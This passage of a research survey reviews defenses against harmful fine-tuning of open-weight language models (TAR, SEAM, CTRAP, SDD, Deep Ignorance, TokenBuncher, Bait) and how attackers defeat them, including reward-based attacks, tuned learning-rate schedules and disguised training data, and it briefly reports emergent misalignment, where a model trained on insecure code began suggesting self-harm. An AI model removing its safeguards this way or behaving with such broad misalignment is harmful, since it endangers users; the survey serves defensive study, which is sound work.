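| CTRAP | Data only | The provider runs the training | 100 to 500 harmful examples, or up to 1,000 steps |
| Deep Ignorance | Full weights | No formal limit | About 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens |

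Step counts are only a rough guide to the size of an attack. Most of the TAR attacks used 64 examples per step, so 500 steps covered 32,000 examples. The Deep Ignorance attacks used 16 per step, so 10,000 steps covered 160,000 examples. That is 20 times as many steps but only five times as many examples. Those 160,000 examples contained 305 million tokens, about 0.06% of the 550 billion used in the model's pretraining. None of these papers tests the wide range of budgets between that and what training a new model would take.

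### TAR: training against simulated attacks

TAR starts with an ordinary safeguard that need not resist tampering. To suppress dangerous knowledge, Tamirisa and colleagues first train the model to turn its internal representations of dangerous text into random vectors. This safeguard cut a Llama 3 model's accuracy on dangerous biology questions from 70.5% to 27.3%, but fine-tuning attacks raised accuracy to 61.6% on average.

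A second phase makes the safeguard harder to remove. Its objective is

$$\min_\theta\ \lambda_{\text{TR}}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{attack}\sim\mathcal{A}_{\text{train}}}\big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}(\text{attack}(\theta);\,\mathcal{D}_{\text{TR}})\big]+\lambda_{\text{retain}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(\theta;\,\mathcal{D}_{\text{retain}})$$

Here attack(θ) is the weights an attacker would have after fine-tuning θ. The tamper-resistance loss, L_TR, is low if the model is still safe with those weights. The expectation averages over a set of simulated attackers. The retain loss preserves the model's performance and internal representations on harmless text, and the two λs set the balance between safety and usefulness.

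The training program repeats five steps:

1. Pick a simulated attacker and fine-tune a copy of the model on its data for 64 steps.
2. At several points along the way, measure the tamper-resistance loss on dangerous text that the attacker did not train on.
3. Calculate the gradient of this loss at the attacked weights.
4. Calculate the gradient of the retain loss at the original weights.
5. Discard the copy and update the original weights using both gradients.

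As a shortcut, the program computes the gradient at the attacked weights but applies it to the original ones, which treats the attack as a fixed shift. Suppose a model has one weight, θ = 2, an attack shifts it by −1.5, to 0.5, and the tamper-resistance loss is the squared distance from 3. The gradient at 0.5 is −5, so with a learning rate of 0.1 the program moves the original weight to 2.5. If the next attack also shifted the weight by −1.5, it would end at 1, and the loss would fall from 6.25 to 4. A real attack could take a different path from the new starting point, so the program simulates a new one each time.

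The choice of tamper-resistance loss matters a great deal. Tamirisa and colleagues got better results by maximizing the entropy of the attacked model's predictions, which is highest when every possible next token is equally likely, than by maximizing the attacker's own loss. When they maximized the attacker's loss, the model learned to make it very high for the first few steps, after which the attacker quickly recovered. In one 1,000-step attack on the finished model, trained to maximize entropy, the attacker's loss never fell below 7, equivalent to a probability of about 0.001 for the correct next token.

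### How TAR performed against 26 attackers

The main tests used the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark, which has 3,668 multiple-choice questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The questions cover expert knowledge related to weapons without asking for the most hazardous details. Random guessing would get 25% of them right. Tamirisa and colleagues ran 26 attacks on the biology model and 24 each on the chemistry and cybersecurity models, usually for 500 steps, and repeated each attack three times. The attacks varied in their data, optimizer, learning rate and batch size, and in whether they changed all the weights or used LoRA.

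| Domain | WMDP accuracy, no defense | TAR before attack | TAR after attack, average | Other knowledge, no defense → TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 67.3% → 54.7% |
| Chemistry | 47.8% | 28.4% | 27.1% | 68.2% → 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 23.6% | 28.6% | 68.2% → 60.7% |

TAR did much better than the best competing method, which averaged 61.3%, 44.3% and 41.3% after the same attacks. TAR also lowered accuracy on unrelated questions by an average of 10.6 points. A developer can reduce this loss by accepting weaker protection. With a quarter of the weight on tamper resistance, the biology model kept 62.5% accuracy on other subjects, but its WMDP score after attack rose from 35.2% to 39.9%.

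Averaging results over the 26 attacks makes TAR's protection look more dependable than it is, because a real attacker can try several attacks and keep the best result. Some of the 26 were weak, including two that trained only on harmless text. TAR's resistance varied against LoRA and against some learning rates unlike those in its training. For each domain, TAR was trained against six simulated attackers, all of which changed every weight, used the same optimizer and used one of two learning rates.

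How well TAR works depends heavily on which attacks its developers simulate during training. In one experiment, a type of attack left out of training raised biology accuracy to 58.7%. After training that included a 64-step version of the same attack, the 500-step version reached only 29.7%. TAR can therefore resist attacks much longer than those it trained on, but it is weaker against kinds of attack its developers didn't foresee.

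The protection also becomes unreliable near the stated budget. Tamirisa and colleagues ran a 1,000-step attack five times, with the training data in a different order each time. The attacker's loss stayed high for the first 500 steps in every run but varied more after that. Simulating longer attacks during training extended the period of resistance but required more compute. Later sections cover independent benchmarks that changed TAR's test settings.

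Protecting refusals worked less well than suppressing knowledge. After five attacks on another version of the model, prompts designed to get around its refusals succeeded 63.9% of the time, compared with 72.5% for a model with ordinary safety training. Before any attack, such prompts succeeded more often on this version than on the original model (31.4% compared with 14.7%), and its conversation score was lower, at 6.3 out of 10 compared with 8.1.

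People can still fine-tune a TAR model for other purposes. Training the biology version on economics text raised its economics score from 59.7% to 64.7%, while its WMDP biology score rose only from 28.1% to 30.1%. But when an attack failed to restore dangerous knowledge, it usually lowered the model's general accuracy. A user could therefore damage the model by accident if they fine-tuned it on an otherwise ordinary dataset that contained some dangerous text.

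### SEAM: tying harmful learning to a loss of ability

Self-degrading models produce that kind of damage on purpose. SEAM does it by controlling the directions of two gradients:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{sd}}(\theta)=\frac{\langle g_a,\,g_b\rangle}{\lVert g_a\rVert\,\lVert g_b\rVert}$$

Here g_a is the gradient of the loss on harmful examples and g_b is the gradient on ordinary ones. This is their cosine similarity, a measure Safe LoRA also uses, and it reaches −1 when the gradients point in opposite directions. SEAM trains the model to lower it.

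A small step of gradient descent on harmful data, with learning rate η, changes the loss on ordinary data by about −η⟨g_a, g_b⟩, where g_a is the gradient of the harmful loss and g_b is the gradient of the ordinary loss. If g_a is (3, 4), g_b is (−3, −4) and η is 0.01, the step lowers the harmful loss by about 0.25 and raises the ordinary loss by about 0.25. If g_b were (4, −3) instead, the step would barely affect the ordinary loss.

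SEAM also trains the model to refuse harmful requests and raises its loss on harmful answers. With a higher loss, an attacker needs more training steps, which do more damage to the model. When Wang and colleagues removed the gradient term and kept the other two, attacks no longer reduced the model's general ability much.

The main test was an attack on a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model using 1,000 harmful examples. In the table, harmfulness is the average score from a classifier, and general ability is the average score on four standard benchmarks. Each figure is an average over 20 runs.

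| Learning rate, as a multiple of the lowest tested | 1× | 2.5× | 4× | 5× | 10× |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness, no defense | 47.3% | 77.5% | 80.4% | 78.8% | 79.5% |
| Harmfulness, SEAM | 2.6% | 3.1% | 5.5% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| General ability, no defense | 51.7% | 50.6% | 49.7% | 49.8% | 50.2% |
| General ability, SEAM | 47.9% | 42.7% | 39.3% | 25.8% | 26.6% |

At the two highest rates, the protected model produced strings of meaningless words. Before an attack, the defense lowered Llama 2's general ability from 51.6% to 50.8% and Llama 3.1 8B's from 61.5% to 55.2%.

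Wang and colleagues count an attack as successful if harmfulness exceeds 10% while general ability stays above 30%. None of the attacks in their main set succeeded, but a few in their other experiments did. One left Llama 3.1 8B with 12.6% harmfulness and 35.5% ability, and another left Llama 3.2 3B with 17.5% harmfulness and 40.4% ability. When the attacker used types of harm that SEAM had not trained on, Llama 2 reached 11.7% harmfulness and 49.7% ability. These harmfulness scores are well below those of undefended models under the same attacks, which ranged from 27.1% to 78.0%.

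### What self-degradation assumes about the attacker's gradients

SEAM assumes that the attacker's updates point roughly along the harmful gradient the defender used, and that the defender's ordinary examples represent the abilities the attacker wants to keep. If an attack moves the weights in another direction, the opposition between g_a and g_b may not matter.

Wang and colleagues tested some attackers who tried to avoid the damage. Adding random noise to the gradients made little difference. Training on ordinary data at the same time preserved slightly more ability, 44.6% instead of 42.7%, and raised harmfulness from 3.1% to 9.4%. The 9.4% result, just below the 10% line, came from the highest weight they tried for the ordinary data. They leave to future work attacks designed to learn one harmful task while protecting general ability.

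An attack that edits the weights directly, without fine-tuning, avoided SEAM's self-destruction mechanism. It succeeded 98% of the time against SEAM and 99% against the original model. Further training on more varied refusals lowered the success rate to 36%, so the protection came from the added training rather than the self-destruction.

Wang and colleagues tried to repair a ruined model with 50 epochs of further training, and its general ability rose only from 24.5% to 25.8%. But an attacker with full weight access still has the original download, so they lose only one training run and can start again with different settings.

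### CTRAP and SDD

Like Booster, CTRAP simulates a single harmful update during safety training. It trains the model so that such an update would make it predict the word "error" regardless of the preceding text. Without a harmful update, the model should still work normally.

Yi and colleagues tested CTRAP on Gemma 2 9B with files of 100 to 500 harmful examples. The average harmful score was 39.4% with ordinary safety training and 5.2% with CTRAP. With CTRAP, the score rose from 2.5% at 300 examples to 11.3% at 500, so larger attacks might be more effective. Across three models, accuracy on three harmless tasks stayed within one percentage point of ordinary training on average.

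The simulated update has to resemble the real attack. In a smaller test, CTRAP's harmful score was 2.2% with the default step size, 12.2% with a step ten times smaller and 10.5% with a step ten times larger. The published tests don't cover an attacker who holds the weights and can choose other settings.

SDD uses ordinary supervised training and does not simulate attacks. Chen and colleagues train the model to answer harmful requests with well-written but irrelevant text, so a question about killing someone might get instructions for making coffee. Harmful fine-tuning then makes the harmful answer more likely and the irrelevant one less likely. They argue that making well-written answers less likely damages the model's general ability.

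This argument has a gap, because a model could become less likely to explain coffee when asked about murder and still explain it well when asked about coffee. The supporting theorem uses a simplified model and proves only that general ability declines under some parameter settings, not that every harmful training run produces those settings. The derivation also assumes that the attacker's objective favors harmful answers over the model's original ones, whereas the threat model allows "any loss function".

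The evidence for SDD therefore comes mainly from experiments, which were promising but small. Training Llama 2-Chat on 100 harmful examples raised the share of answers with the worst possible grade to 80.0% without a defense, while SDD kept it at 0%. Before any attack, SDD had little effect on the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. After harmful training, the SDD model's score fell from 47.0% to 29.3%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. It is unclear how much of this fall SDD caused, because the comparison doesn't include an undefended model's MMLU score after the same attack.

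### Deep Ignorance: leaving the knowledge out

All the defenses above start with a model that has already learned from dangerous text. O'Brien and colleagues instead remove such text before pretraining. They hypothesize that an attacker can easily restore suppressed knowledge but has to teach the model missing knowledge from scratch.

One filter removes biology relevant to weapons from the pretraining data. It first searches each document for terms on a blocklist and keeps those with fewer than two matches, which are about 92% of the documents. A small language model trained as a classifier can then score the rest and remove those rated dangerous. Because the blocklist clears most documents with little computation, the whole process uses less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the main model.

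O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. For the strongest filter, they skipped the classifier and removed every document with two or more matches, about 8% of the pretraining data. They also removed WMDP questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone, because always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the original biology test.

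The filtered models resisted about 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on biology text, more than ten times what earlier defenses had withstood. This held both for attacks that changed every weight and for LoRA. The team found no loss of ability outside biology in tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text also left the filtered models' dangerous knowledge unchanged, whereas it quickly undid circuit breaking, a defense that scrambles a trained model's internal processing of harmful text. (A later section covers a 2026 reanalysis of the filtered models.)

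These models are less capable than other open models of their size, and the tests covered only knowledge that multiple-choice questions can measure. O'Brien and colleagues also tried adding false biology to the training data, expecting this to strengthen the protection. It didn't help, and often raised the filtered models' scores on dangerous questions.

### What filtering assumes about data and foresight

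O'Brien and colleagues don't think 10,000 steps is a large budget. Their attacks took only about 17 hours on two graphics processors, and they expect good training data to be harder to get than computing power. The WMDP datasets and questions cost over $200,000 to make, and actually dangerous material might require more expertise. It is still unknown how much of this material an attacker would need. Filtering is therefore most useful against attackers who have computing power but lack expert documents.

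An attacker who has those documents may not need to fine-tune at all. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on biology papers and gave the models the relevant abstract in the prompt. The filtered models answered well, because filtering removes facts but not the ability to use information in the prompt. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defenses withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the information. The team notes that someone with a good search tool could also read the source directly, which limits how much the model would add.

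Filtering also seems to work better for facts than for general behavior. Detailed scientific knowledge comes from a small set of documents, but a model needs no specialized knowledge to be toxic or willing to help with a crime. Other researchers had trained models on data with toxic and harmful text removed, and these models did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones.

The developer must also decide which subjects are dangerous before pretraining begins. In these experiments, the blocklist came from the same collection of 24,453 biology documents that the attackers later used for fine-tuning, so the results show how filtering performs when the defender has anticipated the subject very well. They provide no evidence about chemistry, cybersecurity or a danger that nobody thought to include. To remove another subject in the same way, the developer would have to filter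 the data again and pretrain a new model, and anyone who had downloaded the old one could keep using it.

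## Which attacker objectives the defenses are built and tested against

Every defense targets some changes in behavior and misses others, and its tests cover only the changes the researchers tried to cause. For example, filtering biology out of the pretraining data hinders an attacker who wants help with biology, but not one who wants a model to write threats.

### Attacker objectives and training objectives

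The most studied attacker objective is to make the model stop refusing harmful requests. A harder objective is to teach it a dangerous skill it lacks. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* covers both but excludes backdoor triggers, on the grounds that attackers plant them before a model's release and have to hide them.

Li and colleagues include trigger-based attacks among fine-tuning attacks. They use "backdoor" for behavior that depends on a trigger and "drift" for a change in safety across many kinds of input. Drift also includes cases where a model starts refusing harmless requests. One attack can cause both a backdoor and drift.

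An attacker may also want a model that behaves badly in general. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) studies how training on a narrow task can produce such a model. In the best-known case, researchers trained a model to write code with hidden security flaws, and it began to suggest self-harm and express racist views when asked about other things. A provider who tests only with harmful requests could miss this behavior, because it appears in response to ordinary questions.

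Finally, a customer may weaken a model's safety without meaning to. Such a customer isn't trying to get around the defense, so a defense's success in this case is little evidence that it would stop a deliberate attack.

An attacker who wants to end refusals can choose among different training objectives, such as supervised training on harmful answers, preference-based training on pairs in which the harmful answer is marked as better, or reward-based training that scores the model's outputs. A defense may also train with one objective while preparing for an attacker who uses another. According to *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026), TAR's official recipe for protecting refusals trains the defender with a preference loss but simulates an attacker who uses supervised training.

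### Which attacks the published tests cover

In their survey, Huang and colleagues list 31 defenses and the kind of attack each was tested against in its own paper. They call an attack vanilla if it uses harmful or harmless data that has not been disguised or specially constructed.

| Attack data in the defense's own tests | Number of defenses |
|---|---|
| Plain harmful data only | 10 |
| Plain harmless data only | 10 |
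| Both kinds of plain data | 8 |
| Anything else | 3 |

The three exceptions are CIFR, which was tested against encoded harmful data, and Security Vectors and SafetyLock, which were tested against data that gives the model a new, obedient identity. CIFR's test is the closest to an attack with a trigger, since a model attacked this way gives harmful answers only to encoded questions. No entry in the list concerns broad misalignment.

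The count slightly understates the range of attacks used in testing. The survey lists the loss that protects the first few tokens as tested on harmful question-and-answer pairs, but Qi and colleagues also tested it against the obedient-identity attack. The list also leaves out 2025 methods such as CTRAP, although newer papers often use the same kind of test. *Safety Anchor* (2026) mixes 10% harmful examples with 90% ordinary ones, much as the Vaccine and Booster papers did in 2024.

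Another table in the survey gives the training method for 38 defenses. It lists supervised fine-tuning for 36 and RLHF for the other two, but one of those two is again the loss for the first few tokens, which trains on answers in the customer's file.

Huang and colleagues decline to say which family works best against which attack. Many defenses were tested on only harmful or only harmless data, and even papers that tested the same type of attack used different datasets. They offer some guesses based on how the methods work. For example, they expect defenses that train against simulated harmful data to do better against harmful data than harmless data.

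### What each family's loss or detector measures

A defense can respond only to what its detector or loss function measures, and this often excludes some objectives from the start.

| Defense | What it measures | Objectives it addresses | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data moderation | Harm visible in the examples, or their effect on a safety loss | Ending refusals with harmful data | Disguised data; jobs in which the harm lies in the reward |
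| User-time regularization | Distance from the safe model, or loss on safety examples | Ending refusals; accidental damage; some broad misalignment | Narrow skills that need only small changes |
| Post-hoc realignment | A direction or set of weights linked to unsafe answers | Ending refusals; accidental damage | Most triggers; new skills |
| Immunization | Loss on refusals or harmful answers, or the model's representation of them | Ending refusals with supervised training | Triggers; kinds of harm missing from the defender's data |
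| TAR and self-degrading models | Safety or general ability after harmful updates | Ending refusals; relearning a chosen subject | Triggers; attacks unlike those the defender prepared for |
| Pretraining filters | Documents about a chosen subject | Teaching that subject | Toxicity; willingness to help with crimes |

Disguising harmful training data can help an attacker avoid detection, even when the attacker only wants to stop the model from refusing requests. In *Defending Against Harmful Supervision Hidden in Benign Samples*, An, Yang and colleagues (2026) greatly reduced detection by embedding harmful text in ordinary examples.

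A defense can fail to protect against an attack when its examples of harmful behavior differ from the attacker's objective. Li and colleagues warn that it may also backfire.

The choice of safety data matters a lot in defending against broad misalignment. Kaczér and colleagues tested several ways to prevent such misalignment while a provider trains a model on a customer's data. A KL penalty worked, but it hindered learning on a harmless arithmetic task that required unfamiliar behavior. Mixing in random examples of ordinary helpful answers allowed normal learning, but it gave only moderate protection and made the model less coherent.

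Their best method chooses the mixed-in examples by comparing an aligned model with several that they had deliberately misaligned. Leaving out a small constant, example *d* gets the score

$$s_d=\frac{\overline{\mathcal L}_{\text{mis}}(d)-\mathcal L_{\text{aligned}}(d)}{\mathcal L_{\text{aligned}}(d)}$$

where the two losses measure how unlikely each kind of model finds the example's answer. If the misaligned models average a loss of 3 and the aligned model has a loss of 2, the score is 0.5. Many of the top-scoring examples were refusals, and training on those made the model less coherent when it answered general questions. The team therefore removed them. The data that best prevented broad misalignment was thus quite different from the refusals that SafeInstr and Lisa mix in.

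The method is meant to let the model learn the narrow task, even when that task is writing insecure code, so an attacker whose objective is that skill would still succeed. Kaczér and colleagues consider it a drawback of the KL penalty that it prevents the model from learning such tasks.

### Refusing compared with not knowing

An attacker who removes a model's refusals gets everything the model learned about a subject in training. The models in *Deep Ignorance* were trained on filtered data, so the attacker gets much less from them.

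Most of the literature is about protecting refusals. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) still describes refusal behavior as what an attacker tries to reverse. Refusals can at least cover any subject the developer thinks of during safety training, while filtering helps mainly with specialized knowledge.

A defender can also change the answers an attacker gets after removing a model's refusals. *Fool's Gold* (2026), which proposes deceiving people who remove safety training from open-weight models, cites evidence that models encode harmfulness separately from refusal. That separation would let a defense alter the content of the answers even after the refusals are gone. SDD's use of irrelevant answers is based on a similar idea.

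### How reward-based training removes safety

The conditions in *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* cover only supervised training, so the paper left preference-based and reward-based attacks to later work, which has been uneven. Li and colleagues write that existing defenses had serious trouble with an attack that reversed the preferences used in RLHF, and Huang and colleagues describe defenses for preference data as under-explored.

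*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) does address preference data, assuming that an attacker swaps the better and worse answers in at most K pairs and that the defender knows K but not which pairs. This assumption could suit a company that buys preference labels from many people, a few of whom are dishonest. But the customer of a fine-tuning service writes the whole training file and could swap every pair.

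Reward-based attacks have received more attention. In a common method called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the model writes several answers to each request and a reward function scores them. Answer *i* then gets an advantage

$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

and training makes answers with positive advantages more likely. If four answers earn rewards of 0, 0, 0 and 1, the last has an advantage of about 1.73 and the others have −0.58. If all four earn the same reward, the model learns nothing from that request.

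RepNoise, Booster and SEAM are designed for attacks that train on a fixed set of harmful answers, but in this attack the model writes its own answers, which change as training proceeds.

*Token Buncher* (Feng, Wei and colleagues, 2025) compared supervised and reward-based attacks using similar amounts of computing, and the reward-based attack was clearly better for an attacker who wants a capable model. The paper tested both on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model and measured harm with StrongREJECT, a set of 313 dangerous requests. The most harmful of three supervised attacks raised the harmful score from 5.8% to 68.1% but cut accuracy on school mathematics from 89.4% to 49.4%. The reward-based attack took under an hour on two graphics processors, raised the harmful score to 78.6% and left accuracy at 89.2%.

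It also raised the same model's accuracy on expert questions with an openly malicious framing from 15.0% to 65.3%. The gain probably came from knowledge the model already had, because the reward measured how harmful an answer was and supplied no facts. If so, a model without that knowledge should gain much less, but the experiments did not include one.

### TokenBuncher: leaving the attacker little to reward

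Feng and colleagues built a defense, TokenBuncher, on the fact that reward-based training needs varied answers. They measure variety by the entropy of the model's predictions, the same quantity that TAR tries to keep high in an attacked model. They prove that the gradient of the attacker's objective J obeys

$$\lVert\nabla_\theta J(\theta)\rVert\le C\sqrt{\bar H(\pi_\theta)}$$

where H̄ is the model's average entropy and C is a constant. A model that splits its probability evenly between two tokens has an entropy of 0.69. At 99% and 1%, the entropy is 0.056. Because of the square root, the limit on the gradient falls only by a factor of about 3.5, so the model has to be extremely sure of its refusals before the attack slows to a crawl.

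Directly lowering entropy on the defender's own harmful questions did not carry over well to the attacker's questions, and the Qwen model still had a harmful score of 42.5% after a reward-based attack. TokenBuncher therefore uses reward-based training. The model writes many answers to harmful requests and gets a higher reward the more certain it is of each token, while a KL penalty keeps its answers to ordinary requests from changing much.

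A second component, the Token Noiser, is designed for attacks that make progress despite the first. It trains the model to give 99% of the probability to the safe token and scatter the remaining 1% at random over all the others. An attack that lowers the safe token's probability then tends to raise the probability of random tokens, so the model produces nonsense.

The table shows results for the same Qwen model. The mathematics column gives accuracy with the defense in place but before any attack.

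| Defense | Harmful score before attack | Harmful score after attack | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.8% | 78.6% | 89.4% |
| RepNoise | 1.9% | 75.4% | 77.0% |
| CTRAP | 0.0% | 68.7% | 60.2% |
| Booster | 0.0% | 57.2% | 69.0% |
| SEAM | 6.1% | 71.9% | 36.4% |
| TokenBuncher | 0.0% | 0.3% | 87.6% |

TokenBuncher's harmful score stayed below 2% on three models and under four reward-based algorithms. Feng and colleagues ran the older defenses at their default settings, and the damage to mathematical ability suggests that those settings suited this model badly. In its designers' tests, SEAM had lowered the general ability of Llama models by only a few points. Tuning might improve the older defenses somewhat, but their protection disappeared within 50 training steps in Feng and colleagues' tests.

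TokenBuncher assumes that the defender's harmful questions resemble the attacker's. When the attacker used questions set in invented scenarios and role-play, the harmful score rose to about 14%. Adding some of that data to the defense brought the score back to 0.5% or less, but a developer who has already published the weights can't make this correction.

The defense also assumes that the attacker relies on reward-based training. Low entropy gives no similar protection against supervised training, where the loss is largest when the model assigns the target answer a low probability. Feng and colleagues tested attackers who combined the two methods. These attackers could regain harmful answers, but the model became less capable in general, and adding SEAM made this decline worse. Feng and colleagues concede that supervised training can still make the model's answers harmful, though with this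 decline in general ability.

### Bait: testing the customer's reward function

A newer defense protects only hosted services. In *Bait*, Huang, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) first showed that the problem is practical by using Tinker to train an open-weight OpenAI model with a harmful reward function for as little as $20. The model's average harmfulness on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, rose from 0.3 to 79.2 out of 100.

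In their threat model, the customer controls the requests and the reward function, while the provider generates the answers and updates the weights. The provider secretly replaces some of the model's answers with openly harmful ones from another model, then compares the average rewards:

$$\delta=\text{mean}(R_{\text{bait}})-\text{mean}(R_{\text{model}})$$

If δ is zero or more, the provider reverses the sign of every reward for that request. For example, if the harmful answers average 8 and the model's own average 1, δ is 7, and training pushes the model away from whatever the customer rewarded. On a legitimate arithmetic task, the harmful answers would earn nothing and the model's correct answers would earn something, so δ would be negative and training would use the rewards unchanged.

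Early in training, Bait wrongly flagged up to 75% of honest requests, because the model was still failing the task and every answer earned zero reward. These errors did little damage, since reversing rewards that are all equal changes nothing.

In the main test, a fifth of the requests were harmful. After training, the harmful score was 28.6 without a defense and 6.8 with Bait, which was also the score before training. The model learned the honest task at least as well with Bait as without it. Results varied more on longer tasks. In a simulated web shop, Bait lowered the score from 61.1 to 22.0, but with a standard deviation of 14 over three runs. Bait added 3.8% to the training time and 47% to the memory needed.

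The paper also limits the chance that Bait misses a harmful reward function:

$$p_{\text{miss}}\le 2\exp\!\left(-\frac{\min(\varepsilon,\,G-\varepsilon)\,\beta^2}{2C^2}\right)$$

Here ε of the G answers are bait, β is the expected value of δ under a harmful reward function, and rewards run from 0 to C. When 6 of 24 answers are bait, β = 7 and C = 10, the limit is 46%, and the measured rate with six bait answers was under 10%. With one bait answer, the limit exceeds 100%, so it guarantees nothing.

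An adaptive attacker who tried to hide the preference for harmful answers raised the miss rate to about 30%. The harmful score still didn't increase, because the attacker couldn't reliably tell the bait from the model's own harmful answers and so spoiled the rewards the attack depended on. With only one bait answer, the same attacker reached a harmful score of 13.7. Huang, Balashankar and colleagues leave other adaptive attacks to future work.

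Bait checks for a preference for openly harmful answers, so it might miss a reward function that favors a trigger or a narrow dangerous skill. It also requires access to the rewards, which the provider would not have with Tinker's custom-loss interface.

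## What happens when the attacker chooses the training settings

Someone who trains a downloaded model can try many learning rates, run lengths and random seeds, then keep the most harmful result. If each attempt succeeds with probability q, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

$$1-(1-q)^n$$

An attack that works 30% of the time has an 83% chance of succeeding at least once in five runs, and one that works 5% of the time has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once in 40 runs. A defense that stops most attempts can therefore still fail against most attackers who retry.

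### The dispute over RepNoise and TAR

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) showed in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* how much a few extra attempts by an attacker can matter. They tested the models that the designers of RepNoise and TAR had published and, like those designers, used only fine-tuning attacks.

Qi and colleagues reran the original attacks on RepNoise with the original code and settings, but shuffled the training examples. The original tests had always presented the examples in the same order, so every rerun gave the same result. They tried five random orders at each of three learning rates. At the two higher rates, the worst run left the defended model almost as harmful as an undefended one after the same attack. The published scores fell within the range of the new runs, so the original measurements were accurate but happened to be favorable. When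 Qi and colleagues switched to a widely used training library, the attack succeeded more consistently.

Nguyen and colleagues saw the same instability when they repeated their own attacks on RepNoise with new seeds.

TAR had a similar problem. Qi and colleagues reran three 1,000-step attacks on its biology model, five times each. According to the original paper, two of these attacks had failed completely, and the third had raised accuracy on dangerous biology questions to about 45%. The best of the five reruns of each attack reached more than 60%, compared with about 70% for the undefended model. A small change to the learning-rate schedule made the attack succeed almost every time.

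That change worked because of how TAR resisted the original attacks. The loss jumped sharply in the first few steps of those attacks, and Qi and colleagues suspect that this instability damaged the model before it could relearn anything. The knowledge apparently remained in the model, since fine-tuning on data without the dangerous material also restored much of the biology score. RepNoise had the same weakness, and fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples restored much of the model's tendency to answer harmful questions.

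Qi and colleagues also objected to how the first version of the TAR paper reported its results. Its main table averaged over 28 attacks, 20 of which trained on the same biology dataset with different settings. LoRA training largely broke the defense, but only two of the 28 attacks used LoRA, so those results barely affected the average.

Tamirisa and colleagues accepted part of the criticism in a revised version of their paper. They had found two faults, one of which was that the supposedly harmless data used to train TAR contained a significant amount of the material TAR was meant to suppress. As a result, an early TAR model that scored about 25% on the standard biology test scored more than 45% when Qi and colleagues changed the format of the questions. Tamirisa and colleagues cleaned the data and trained new models, which no longer had this weakness. Qi and colleagues confirmed the improvement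 but found that the new biology model had become overly sensitive to harmless biology questions.

The other fault was in a software library, which overrode the team's choice of random seeds. As a result, the test attacks presented their data only in orders already used in TAR's training. After fixing this, Tamirisa and colleagues claimed consistent resistance for only 500 steps.

This claim is much narrower than the original, which was resistance to as many as 5,000 steps. The attacks that Qi and colleagues list for TAR all ran for 1,000 steps, so they refute the original claim but don't directly test the new one.

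Rosati and colleagues had already conceded in the RepNoise paper that their method was very sensitive to its settings. At the same learning rate, RepNoise withstood three passes through the attack data with one random seed but failed after a single pass with another. They left averages over several seeds out of their main results because of this sensitivity.

Qi and colleagues think a defense can be useful without stopping every attacker. They compare a good claim about a defense to the rating of a burglar-resistant safe, which certifies that the safe can withstand an expert with common tools for 15 minutes. A developer can plan around a limit like that if the defense has been tested against the attacks the claim covers.

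### Searching for the strongest attack

In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) replaced hand-picked attack settings with an automated search. Their main experiment covered 21 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, with up to 8 billion parameters. Five were versions of Llama 3 8B Instruct to which other researchers had added a defense, such as TAR or circuit breaking.

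The team attacked each model in nine ways. Two attacks trained on harmless text, to represent customers who weaken safety by accident. Six trained on harmful examples, using different kinds of data and changing either all the weights or only a LoRA adapter. The last changed the model's internal representations while it answered, without changing its weights.

For each model and each fine-tuning attack, a program ran 40 trials. It varied the learning rate over a thousandfold range, the length of training up to 1,024 steps, and a few other settings, using the results of earlier trials to choose the settings for later ones. The attack on internal representations took seven to eight times as much computation, so the team used a single configuration for it.

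A language model then graded the attacked model's answers to the StrongREJECT requests on a scale from 0 to 1. A refusal scores 0, and a specific, convincing answer to a harmful request scores close to 1.

This attacker still has less freedom than someone with full weight access. All the fine-tuning attacks used supervised training rather than training with rewards, and all used the AdamW optimizer. In a smaller test on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, adding two other optimizers to the search didn't produce a stronger attack. Raising the number of harmful examples from 64 to 3,000 increased the best score from about 0.63 to about 0.7. The benchmark's results are therefore best read as a minimum for what an attacker could achieve.

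### Why the search limits the loss of ability

A search that looked only for the highest harmfulness score could pick a broken model, one that may comply with every harmful request but be of little use to a criminal. When Hossain and colleagues ran such a search, one attack on Qwen3-8B cut the model's accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, from 59% to 18%. Guessing would get about 10% right, since the questions have ten answer choices.

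The main results therefore include only attacks that lowered MMLU-Pro accuracy by at most 10% of its starting value. Qwen3-8B started at 59%, so the attacked model had to score at least about 53%. A looser limit of 20% let the search find more harmful models, especially among the small Qwen ones.

The team chose MMLU-Pro as its single test of general ability because scores for other abilities usually fell with it. When an attack lowered MMLU-Pro accuracy by at least 10%, scores for following instructions, conversation, mathematics and coding each fell by at least 10% in 79% to 89% of cases.

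The limit also gives credit to a self-degrading defense such as SDD, because the benchmark doesn't count an attack that ruins the model as a success. But the limit is measured from the defended model's accuracy just before the attack. If a defense has already cut accuracy to 18%, the attacker only has to keep it above about 16%. The harmful score therefore has to be read together with how much the defense itself reduced the model's ability.

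### Results for ordinary and defended models

For each of the 21 models, at least one attack scored above 0.74 while staying within the limit. The worst-case scores of undefended models with 7 or 8 billion parameters ranged from 0.86 to 0.90.

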